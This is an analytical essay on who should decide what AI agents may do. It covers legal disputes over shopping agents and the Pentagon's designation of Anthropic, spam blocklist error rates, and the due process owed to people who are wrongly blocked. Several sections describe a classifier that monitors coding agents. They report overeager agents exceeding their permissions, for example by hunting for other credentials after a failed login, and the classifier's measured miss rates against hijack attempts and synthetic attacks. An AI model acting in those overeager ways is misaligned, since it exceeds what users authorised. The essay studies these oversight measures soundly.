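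On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes faithfulness as the foundation. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries, and its models remain subject to human oversight. Within those limits, the models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that.

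The Model Spec and auto mode both set some limits that users can't change and give them wide control within those limits. When a user's instructions are incomplete, OpenAI wants its models to use judgment, whereas auto mode's classifier keeps a soft denial in place until the user is specific. The difference makes sense because the Model Spec guides the model that does the work, which would be useless if it needed exact instructions for everything. Auto mode's rules guide a separate check on the model doing the work, and a check based on guesses about what users probably wanted would be even worse.

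Neither company includes site owners in its ranking of who can instruct an agent, though they may benefit from a rule against causing harm. Site owners have had to press their claims by blocking agents and going to court.

### The shopper's permission and Amazon's refusal

A site owner's claim rests on property. Amazon pays for its servers and sets conditions on their use. Its terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional Assistant that can shop inside the user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the Assistant did this without identifying itself, so Amazon couldn't tell it from a human customer. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant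 out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that order on 4 August. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. They did not decide whether the shopper's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal.

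Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the answer depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the shopper's machine and requests pages from Amazon as any other browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others filed in support of Perplexity. The judges concluded that it is the shopper who accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason.

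Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in your address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not take up that argument, but they counted two practical concerns against Amazon. Amazon's reading of the law might expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), and an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

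The ruling is narrow. The judges did not address tort claims, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on the case alongside McCarthy, says site owners need a way to turn away hostile traffic, but he expects them to overclaim any right the law gives them. If every site's terms could bind every visitor's agent, people might have to check for permission before each task or risk a lawsuit.

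On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused another request from Amazon to keep Perplexity out. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. Because the judges ruled only on the record before them, new facts about the Assistant could still change the outcome.

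The evening before that filing, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon's store from it. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's choice whether to take part. The comparison is fair on openness, but a Muse user already has an Amazon account and could buy the same thing by hand.

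Some of Amazon's complaints about Muse are stronger than others. Amazon says the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Those are reasonable concerns for a shop, although Meta says Muse can't see anyone's password. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. That may cost Amazon money, but a customer is free to ignore a shop's recommendations, and it's hard to see why an agent shouldn't be free to do the same.

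The August ruling may not help Meta much. Cloudflare classifies Muse as an agent that controls a cloud computer or browser. If Muse reaches Amazon from a machine that Meta runs, Meta can't simply repeat Perplexity's argument that the shopper's own computer made the visit.

### What site owners can enforce

A site can refuse an agent only if it can recognise one. Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, and in Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) the company reports that more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites is automated. It offers them tools to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. Since July 2026 all of them have been able to treat search bots, agents and bots that collect training data differently, and to protect pages that carry advertising, according to Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026).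 (Cloudflare also curates its own register of approved bots and agents, which Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls a form of gatekeeping.)

Cloudflare made the fuller case for site owners in Bryan Becker's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026). Becker is mainly concerned with agents that run on somebody else's servers, because the site then deals with the agent and may never learn who sent it. He lists 14 resulting problems. For example, the site may have to bear the cost of a disputed order, or supply an article to an agent without anyone seeing the adverts. He proposes an Intermediation Principle, under which an agent's presence should not change the business relationship between user and site or either side's security duties.

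*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes three new controls that became available to site owners the same week. Owners can see which agents visit, and they can block some agents only on pages that carry adverts. They can also use a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for one person behind a shared agent, to act against an abusive user without shutting out everyone else who uses that agent. MAPS, by contrast, listed Peacefire because of what other customers of the same host were selling.

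Cloudflare sells its services to site owners, so it isn't a neutral judge of who bears the costs. But Becker concedes that sites can't keep refusing all intermediaries once most of their traffic comes from agents. His proposals would let a site hold each visitor responsible, a more modest claim than a right to exclude every agent.

A site owner's refusal also does less damage than a central operator's, because it covers only one site and the user can find out who objected. Amazon told Muse's users in a popup that an unauthorised agent was violating its terms. Users who dislike that can complain to Amazon or shop elsewhere.

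### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's limits

The state claims the right to decide because it has a democratic mandate. Lessig made a similar case against the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL), an anti-spam blocklist, when he argued that people should make political choices together. The objection is that officials often act before any legislature has settled the question, and may then be enforcing only their own preferences.

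In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or deploy autonomous weapons. The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated the company a supply-chain risk. They ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

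The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The courts have reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and set the designation aside on 27 August. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record of evidence that the government produced to justify its actions "slim."

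The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, weighing a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted by MeriTalk. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

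Anthropic's side argued that the government can decline to buy the model if it doesn't suit the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a good argument against the ban on unrelated business, which went well beyond what a dissatisfied customer needs. The Yale Journal on Regulation points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

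That answer is weaker for an army that already depends on the product. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Part of that worry applies to any policy service. Employers who keep auto mode's defaults receive Anthropic's later changes to them, so they depend on rules the company hasn't written yet.

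Thayer's argument depends heavily on the word "lawful." If a legislature has considered a use and permitted it, a company that forbids it is narrowing a choice that voters' representatives made. But a use may also be lawful only because legislators haven't yet addressed the technology. The state would have a stronger claim to decide if it relied on a statute about autonomous weapons or AI surveillance than it has when an official refuses a supplier's terms.

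### An independent body

Every party to these disputes has something to gain, which is the best argument for giving the decision to an independent body. Such a body would not sell agents or run a shop, and it could apply the same rules to Amazon and to a one-person blog.

Existing efforts are narrower. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* describes proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a technical standards body, for agents to prove their identity and the authority a person has given them. Cloudflare has announced a coalition that will take similar work to standards bodies, though Rijo notes that its members are unnamed. Such a standard can establish that an agent works for a particular customer, but the site still has to decide whether to let it in. Levine's mail standard likewise let each list's operator decide what it contained.

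A body with power over the decisions themselves would face a harder objection, which is that being impartial doesn't give it authority. An organisation independent of the parties may also be accountable to none of them, as Vixie himself worried about the RBL. Giving users, makers and site owners seats on its board would make it accountable to them, but would also bring back the interests it was meant to exclude.

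### Whose harm it is

None of the six claims is good enough for every action, so the decider should probably depend on who would be harmed.

When an agent's action would harm only the user, the user should decide. An operator can reasonably insist on a clear request before an agent deletes a week of the user's work, but has little reason to refuse once the request is clear. If the work belongs to an employer, the employer should decide instead.

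When the harm would fall on someone else, the user's permission isn't enough. Anthropic's rules partly reflect this. Describing a repository as private makes it an acceptable destination for confidential material, but never for secrets or for personal or entrusted data. But the ranking of denials doesn't follow the same principle. Deploying to production is a soft denial, which a specific request overrides, even though a bad deployment could cut off thousands of customers. Sending private data outside is a hard denial, even when the data belongs to the user who asked. Anthropic describes the classifier as blocking actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. These features are probably easier to recognise in a command than who it would hurt.

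If an agent buys the wrong coat on Amazon, the customer is left with it and Amazon may have to handle a dispute. The customer should therefore choose what to buy, and Amazon should be able to exclude people who abuse the service and require agents to identify themselves. Amazon has a much weaker claim when it objects to how the customer chose the coat.

Some harms, such as mass surveillance, fall on the public at large. Neither a user nor an AI's maker can consent to mass surveillance for everyone else, so the law should decide whether to allow it. Until it does, a company can decline to take part. A company that declines claims less authority than one that forbids the work, because others remain free to do it, but the difference shrinks as the company becomes harder to replace.

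A practical problem with dividing decisions this way is that somebody has to judge whom an action could harm before anyone knows whose decision it is. The same `terraform apply` command might wreck a developer's test server or take down a hospital's booking system. In auto mode, the classifier has to use the text it receives to distinguish these cases, so whoever writes its rules has some influence even over choices that should belong to the user.

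## Wrongful blocks and missed harms

Any classifier that has to tell a test server from a hospital's booking system will sometimes get it wrong. A *false positive* is a harmless action or party that the service blocks, and a *false negative* is a harmful one that it allows. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it allows. The chance that a particular block was a mistake depends on both rates and on how common harmful actions are.

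*Collateral blocking* affects an innocent party who shares an address or domain with a guilty one. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who had to pass a CAPTCHA on any website behind Cloudflare because someone else on the same public IP address was running a spam campaign. Cloudflare advised getting a new address, which many people can't do or can't afford. Spam did come from the address, so an operator that checked its blocklist entry by entry would have found no mistake, and the innocent user would still have had to pass the tests.

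### Errors and disagreements

Whether a block is an error depends on the rule used to judge it. Suppose MIT's mail server was open to strangers but had never carried spam when ORBS listed it. The listing would have been correct under ORBS's rule but a false positive on the RBL, which listed servers only after actual spam. MIT and ORBS could have agreed on every fact and still disagreed about whether open servers should be listed.

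Lists of dangerous websites have the same problem today. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, compared three free lists against a week of real traffic on a network serving research and educational institutions. Of the 1.79 million distinct names in the traffic, one list matched 27, another 236 and the largest 2,907, and only 30 names appeared on more than one list. The curators meant different things by "threat", and one kept blocking a popular domain that another took care never to block. The study doesn't determine who was wrong, which would have required choosing a definition first.

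Vague rules also cause mistakes that better wording can prevent. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 24 models on synthetic tool calls labelled against 28 rules. With the bare rules, one model, Jev 1.14, interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. When examples and counterexamples were added to the rules, it interrupted 4.8%, and its detection of violations rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. A filter that blocks less usually catches less, so improvement on both measures suggests that the bare rules had not made clear what they covered. Beno works for Agent Approve, a vendor in this field, and real tool calls may be messier than synthetic ones.

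### Four spam lists in 2008

In June 2008, Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian measured how often four blocklists were wrong about mail reaching an academic network of more than 7,000 machines (*Shades of Grey*). Over about ten days they captured 1,074,508 delivered messages, roughly 80% of them spam, and checked the senders against each list. There were too many messages to sort by hand, so they used SpamAssassin, a mail filter that scores each message, and counted a score above 5 as spam. On four mailboxes that people had sorted by hand, SpamAssassin wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the legitimate mail and missed around 5% of the spam.

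| Blocklist | Legitimate messages from listed senders | Spam from unlisted senders |
|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 0.2% | 98.4% |
| SORBS | 9.5% | 64.8% |
| SpamCop | 2.3% | 34.9% |
| Spamhaus | 0.6% | 36.3% |

The SORBS blocklist included six Gmail servers that were sending the network a lot of legitimate mail. Anyone who wrote through those servers shared an address with any Gmail users who had sent spam, though Sinha and colleagues could not establish why SORBS had listed the servers. The blocklists rarely had the same false positives, so a mail server that blocked only senders on at least two lists would have avoided most of these mistakes. Even combined, the lists missed about 21% of spam, and most of the senders they missed appeared on the network for only a second.

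Spamhaus's false positive rate was 0.6% when SpamAssassin's spam threshold was 5 and 4.0% when it was 5.5, though Spamhaus's list was the same in both cases. The higher threshold reclassified some borderline messages as legitimate, and Spamhaus had listed many of their senders. A critic and a defender of Spamhaus could therefore use the same ten days of mail to quote rates that differed almost sevenfold.

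Using SpamAssassin to evaluate blocklists is also questionable. It comes with some of them already configured, as John Levine mentions in *When DNSBLs go bad* (2015), and the study used a default configuration with two additions. If a listing added points to a message's score, the blocklists were partly measured against their own listings, which would make them look more accurate than they were.

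### Who else is using the address

Ramanathan and colleagues estimated how many people might suffer collateral blocking. They collected 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020 and looked for two kinds of reused address. Several people can share one address at the same time through a home or office router, and an internet provider can later reassign one customer's address to another.

The researchers identified shared addresses by contacting users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and noting when two or more replied at once from the same address. They identified addresses that pass from one user to another using 16 months of logs from small measurement devices that volunteers keep at home. About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and about 53% contained at least one reassigned address. In the worst cases, an address had 78 active users or stayed on a list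 for all 44 days of the longer collection period.

The typical case was much milder. For 68.5% of the shared addresses on blocklists, the researchers found only two users. Addresses that changed hands left the lists after three days on average, compared with nine for listed addresses in general. But these counts are mostly too low, because the method for finding shared addresses misses everybody who doesn't use BitTorrent. The method for finding addresses that changed hands may count too many in places, since it assumes that if one address changes hands, the 255 around it do too. The study also counts people who could be blocked, and whether they were depends on which networks used the lists and how. Of 65 network operators who answered the researchers' survey, 59% said they used blocklists to block traffic directly.

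An operator can have good reason to accept some collateral blocking. Ramanathan and colleagues think a network under a flood of hostile traffic should block every address on the relevant list, including reused ones. For spam, they recommend greylisting, which typically delays suspicious mail instead of refusing it. This seems right, because a flood that cuts off everyone is worse than a block that cuts off a few for the same time, whereas suspicious mail can be delayed.

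### Auto mode at Anthropic

Anthropic has measured how often auto mode makes mistakes about the work of Anthropic employees. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and had two stages. The first was a fast yes-or-no check that leaned towards blocking. If the result was to block, a slower second stage reasoned about the same material before deciding.

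| | Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 | Synthetic data leaks missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. For example, an agent whose login fails might search the machine for other credentials. The second stage cleared most false alarms but also some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped.

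The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. The 10,000 calls came from people who work at an AI company, and a hospital's programmers may ask their agents for different things. Anthropic has since changed the model and given the classifier more information, so today's rates are probably different.

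In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic counts that as an error because its rules require the user to be specific. A user who did want the force-push would consider the decision correct and a refusal a false positive.

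### The tester study

Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default rests partly on a comparison with people. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but didn't know its purpose.

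The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that auto mode allowed, so 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

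This is good evidence that clicking through prompts protects people poorly. It is weaker evidence about a careful engineer working on a system she is responsible for, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, so they may pay more attention when the question is bigger and comes less often.

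The published comparison also counts only missed harms, so a tester or classifier that refused every command would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would include how many harmless commands each refused in the same sessions.

Anthropic's other evidence supports the same conclusion but also has gaps. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and people who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that agreed to share data.

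Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But Anthropic's latest models had resisted nearly all such attempts even with no permission checks, so this result is weak evidence about the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found weaknesses in the classifier. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic commissioned or ran all of these studies, and it sells the product.

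### What a 0.4% error rate means

Suppose an agent makes 200 harmless calls that go to the classifier, each with a 0.4% chance of a wrongful block. If the errors are independent, meaning that one tells you nothing about the next, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

$$1-(1-0.004)^{200}\approx 0.55$$

or about 55%. With 50 calls it is about 18%.

The errors probably aren't independent. A classifier that doesn't recognise a company's code host is likely to block upload after upload to it, while an employee who never uses that host has no trouble. At the same average error rate, clustering means fewer sessions have a wrongful block, but those that do have several. It therefore makes sense for auto mode to pause after three blocks in a row. Three independent false positives in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries, so a run of three suggests that either the agent is attempting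 something it shouldn't or the classifier has misunderstood the situation.

A second calculation asks how many blocks are correct. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 is harmful, that the classifier catches 83% of harmful calls (the complement of the 17% it missed), and that it wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. In a million calls, 100 are harmful and the classifier blocks 83 of them. It also blocks about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless calls. The share of blocks that are correct is

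$$\frac{83}{83+4000}\approx 0.02$$

so about 98% of the blocks are mistakes. The first stage alone would catch ten more harmful calls, at the price of some 81,000 more wrongful blocks, which explains why Anthropic added the second stage.

The 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Harmful calls | Correct blocks, as a share of all blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
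| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% |

Few operators can know which row applies to them, because they would have to find the harmful calls they missed. Treating blocks as proof of prevented harm is therefore risky. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". If 0.4% of harmless calls were wrongly blocked, sessions with 26 harmless calls each would produce that figure without any harmful actions. Some of Gusto's denials were surely right, but we can't tell how many from the 10% figure.

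A check can still be worth having if 98% of its blocks are wrong. On these numbers, it makes about 48 wrongful blocks for each harmful action it stops. Anthropic says that after a wrongful block, the agent usually retries once and finds another way. Forty-eight retries are worth it to save a production database. The check looks less worthwhile to an affected party, such as the owner of a website that the agent is wrongly blocked from visiting. The agent will probably use a different site instead, so the owner loses a visitor even though the user is delayed by only a few seconds.

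### One mistake, many adopters

Suppose 1,000 companies each run their own check, and each check has a 0.4% chance of wrongly blocking a particular website. If their errors are independent, about four companies will block it, and the owner can still reach the rest. Now suppose they all rely on one service with the same error rate. There is a 0.4% chance that all 1,000 companies block the site, and otherwise none of them do.

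The average is four wrongful blocks in both cases, but the spread is very different. If $N$ is the number of adopters, $p$ the error rate and $\rho$ the correlation between any two adopters' errors, the variance of the number of wrongful blocks is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

The standard deviation is about 2 with independent checks ($\rho = 0$) and about 63 with one shared service ($\rho = 1$). Real adopters fall in between, since companies that run their own checks may still copy the same list.

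In an extreme case on the morning of 31 January 2009, Google's search engine attached the warning "This site may harm your computer" to nearly every search result in the world for up to an hour. Clicking on a result produced an error message, according to Gaither (2009), in *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’*. The warning was meant for sites on a list of harmful addresses, but during an update somebody entered a single slash, which the software matched to every address on the web. Gmail used the same malware filters, so some legitimate mail also went to spam that morning, as Taylor (2009) explained in *This morning's spam filter issue*.

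Google released its updates in stages, but these left only 13 minutes to catch the problem before it reached the last users. Errors began at 6:27 for the first users and at 6:40 for the last, according to the statement reproduced in *Google's Warning Message Sent by Mistake* (Needle, 2009). Google first said that the list came from StopBadware, a nonprofit, as The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (2009) recorded. It then corrected itself, saying that Google maintained the list and StopBadware helped with the criteria.

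The Abusive Host Blocking List (AHBL) failed for a different reason. After 11 years its operators no longer wanted to maintain it, but thousands of mail servers kept querying it. On 26 December 2014 its publisher, Brielle Bruns, gave a last warning that from 1 January the public lists would return "listed" for every address (quoted in *Reminder*, 2014). She wanted the remaining users to notice and stop querying the lists. The operator had closed its list openly, but the adopters had stopped maintaining their software.

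How much mail the AHBL shutdown blocked depended on each server's settings. A server that used AHBL as one item in a score, instead of refusing every listed sender, might reject only borderline messages. Word to the Wise's *AHBL Wildcards the Internet* (2015) therefore doubted that the shutdown would get everyone's attention, and many small servers run untouched until the hardware fails.

AHBL at least gave notice. When the maintainer of another list, blackholes.us, shut it down, its servers' addresses passed to an unrelated company. *Check your email servers* (Goldsmith, 2009) reported that the company grew tired of the queries and began answering "yes" to all of them.

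The third incident was much smaller and affected people familiar with blocklists. From 8 August 2025, the server for NANOG, the network operators' mailing list, went on and off a Spamhaus blocklist every few hours. Hoydic (2025), in *FYI*, noticed because one of his servers was refusing the mailing list's messages, though copies still arrived over IPv6, the newer addressing system. An administrator of the mailing list complained that Spamhaus gave little information and said the server sent only the mailing list's messages. By the morning of 11 August, the entry was gone and the delayed mail was going out.

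Levine, replying on NANOG, said that the entry came from an automated system with a low error rate, and that he hadn't seen a false positive like this for some time. But Spamhaus's *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)* describes a list of addresses that send "low-reputation email", which can include poorly maintained mailing lists. The administrator complained that some members click "report spam" when they want to unsubscribe. Nobody established that such clicks caused the listing, but if they did, the system may have followed its rule and still blocked mail that engineers had asked for.

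A low error rate can also produce many errors at this scale. Spamhaus adds 300,000 to 400,000 addresses to this list every day. It claims "extremely low false positives" but gives no figure. If one in a thousand new entries were wrong, Spamhaus would wrongly list 300 to 400 addresses a day. It says its lists protect 4.5 billion mailboxes.

### Correcting everyone at once

A defender of central control could cite the same incidents. Google fixed its warnings by reverting one file, and each user had the problem for only about 40 minutes. By the next day, Google had also moved most of the misfiled mail back to people's inboxes. Users didn't have to install anything or understand what had gone wrong. Likewise, when Anthropic strengthened its classifier after Apollo's tests, adopters didn't have to write new rules themselves.

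With AHBL, the repair was left to adopters. Somebody had to edit the configuration of every server that still queried the list, and many servers had nobody to do it. Levine once set up false "listed" answers, with insulting messages attached, for people who had mistyped the name of a small list he runs. Several years later, their servers were still sending queries. He used to oppose shutting lists down with false answers and now leans towards it, but he thinks the real solution is for mail software to run his standard's test automatically and drop the lists that fail.

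A fault in a central system can take hours to repair, and the repair can't undo all the harm. On 24 January 2026 a brief fault in Gmail's mail processing set off automatic retries that overloaded its spam checks. Google's engineers got an alert within ten minutes, but the problem lasted four hours and 53 minutes, according to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026). Meanwhile, Gmail delivered some messages unscanned, with a banner warning people to be careful. Many users shared the checks that failed, and restoring the service couldn't help anyone who had already trusted a fraudulent message.

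A wrongful block also gets corrected only if somebody notices it. Google's slash error affected almost every search worldwide, so it was hard to miss, and NANOG's members included people who read server logs as part of their jobs. If a central service wrongly blocks one small blog, the service's operator sees nothing unusual, and readers' agents move on to another page. The block then lasts until the blog's owner finds out and persuades the operator to reverse it.

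## Notice, reasons and appeal

To get a wrongful block reversed, a blog's owner has to learn that the block exists, find out what prompted it and reach someone who can lift it. The procedures that make this possible are called *due process*, which in constitutional law means the procedures a government owes people before, or soon after, it takes something from them. Six parts of due process matter most for a blocklist or an agent check.

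*Published rules* let the owner learn in advance what would get the blog blocked, and let outsiders check whether the operator follows its own criteria. *Notice* means the owner learns of the block. *Reasons* connect the rules to this blog. "A file on your server installs malware" gives the owner something to fix or deny, while "low reputation" does not. A *chance to answer* means that someone who can change the decision considers the owner's reply. A *decider with no stake* loses nothing by admitting a mistake. A *timely remedy* lifts the block while the blog still has readers.

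An appeal form is of little use to an owner who hasn't been given reasons, because they can only guess what to write. Even all six parts together can't fix a bad rule, so they wouldn't have settled MIT's dispute with ORBS.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

Procedure costs time and money, so how much of it should an affected party get? American courts usually answer with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided in 1976. George Eldridge received Social Security disability payments until officials reviewed his medical reports and decided that he was no longer disabled. They told him why and let him reply in writing, but he wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The court considered three factors:

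1. the private interest at stake, meaning how much the person could lose;
2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost by six votes to two. The encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* explains that he could still have a hearing later and would receive all the payments he had missed if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because a family on welfare might have nothing to live on while it waited.

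As a rough formula, let $L$ be the loss from a wrongful decision, $e_0$ the chance of error without the safeguard, $e_1$ the chance with it, and $B$ the safeguard's cost. The safeguard is worth having if

$$L(e_0-e_1) > B$$

This calculation helps to show when a blocklist should review its entries, though judges don't make it. Suppose a wrongful listing costs a small shop $2,000, one listing in 100 is wrong, and a human check would catch half of the mistakes. Checking every listing would save an average of $10 per check. If the operator checks only disputed listings, and one in five of those is wrong, the average saving rises to $200 per check. Review on request can therefore be worth paying for even when checking every listing in advance is not.

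The constitutional guarantee of due process binds governments, so Spamhaus and Anthropic don't have to apply the test. But private services also make mistakes that harm people, and they have to decide how much to spend on preventing them. A common reason for asking less of private businesses, that dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere, doesn't apply to a listed sender, because it never chose the operator.

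The test needs some adjustment for a private service. The third factor should include the protection of users and the operator's reasonable costs, but not its wish to avoid embarrassment. The procedure should also depend on the operator's reach. A hobbyist whose list protects a dozen mail servers can reasonably offer less than a company whose list protects billions of mailboxes. A blocked website should also get its review sooner than Eldridge did, because a late hearing is a worse remedy for a site that cannot recover the readers it lost.

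### What RFC 6471 recommends

Blocklist operators have their own guidance on procedure, RFC 6471, which Lewis and Sergeant wrote for an anti-spam research group. The group published it in January 2012. It is informational, so nobody enforces it.

They want operators to publish their criteria for adding and removing entries, and to follow them. An operator should record why each entry exists, preferably in public, and offer a private way to request removal, with a reply that should come within two days and must come within seven. Entries should normally expire unless the reason for them persists. An operator who handles removals by hand should have several administrators, so that removals continue when one is away. If a detection system misfires, the operator should be ready to delete the doubtful entries it created in bulk.

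The guidance covers published rules, reasons, a chance to answer and a timely remedy. It covers notice less fully, since the operator doesn't have to contact anyone it lists. It also doesn't provide for an independent decision-maker. An operator may end the exchange by telling the requester that further discussion won't lead to removal.

The guidance is also neutral about what the rules contain. Lewis and Sergeant mention "spite listings" of people who have insulted the operator, and see nothing inherently wrong with these if the operator discloses the practice. A sender on such a list would know why it was there, but that wouldn't make the listing fair.

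### SPEWS, which took no mail

The Spam Prevention Early Warning System (SPEWS) was an anonymously run blocklist in the early 2000s. In its *Frequently Asked Questions, Comments and Answers*, SPEWS answered the question of how to contact it with "One does not." It received no email, but a listed party could post to a public newsgroup, where an editor might see the message and check the entry. The operators warned companies hosting spammers that the replies there would not be kind.

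*What to do if you're listed on SPEWS* (2007) describes a newsgroup where people regularly posted removal requests, most of them apparently aimed at SPEWS. They got plenty of replies, but other readers couldn't remove an entry. Many posters also had no accusation to answer, because SPEWS had normally listed their internet provider or host rather than them. Their addresses stayed on the list until the provider dealt with its spammers. The provider might have an answer to the accusation, but it could hardly discuss a customer's account in a newsgroup, which is a good reason for the private channel that Lewis and Sergeant recommend.

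SPEWS's operators denied being unaccountable and said they answered to their own users and clients, who wouldn't want to lose valuable mail. That gave them some reason to be careful, but it protected a sender only if recipients noticed that the sender's mail was missing.

The operators also had a practical reason for staying out of reach. They had started SPEWS partly because other lists had become "bogged down due to an overload of requests", and they thought MAPS spent too much effort dealing with the public. Ferriby (2002), in *SPEWS?*, suspected that they also wanted to make themselves hard to sue.

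An operator nobody can reach also misses corrections it would want. In July 2007 the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, found that a blocklist called APEWS appeared to be using one of the center's data feeds. The feed was an unfiltered list of frequently reported addresses that SANS had never meant anyone to block. APEWS was also expanding each address into a range of 32,768 addresses. Every attempt to contact the operators failed, so Liston (2007), in *APEWS.ORG*, publicly asked them to get in touch.

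### The SORBS fine

SORBS accepted removal requests but asked some senders to pay. Under the terms Evron (2005) quoted on the NANOG mailing list, a sender who had reformed, or had never been a spammer, had to give US$50 to an approved charity for each spam message connected with the listing. SORBS called this a "fine". According to a message to a Debian mailing list in 2006, the payer sent SORBS a receipt from the charity, which SORBS checked because some people forwarded fakes.

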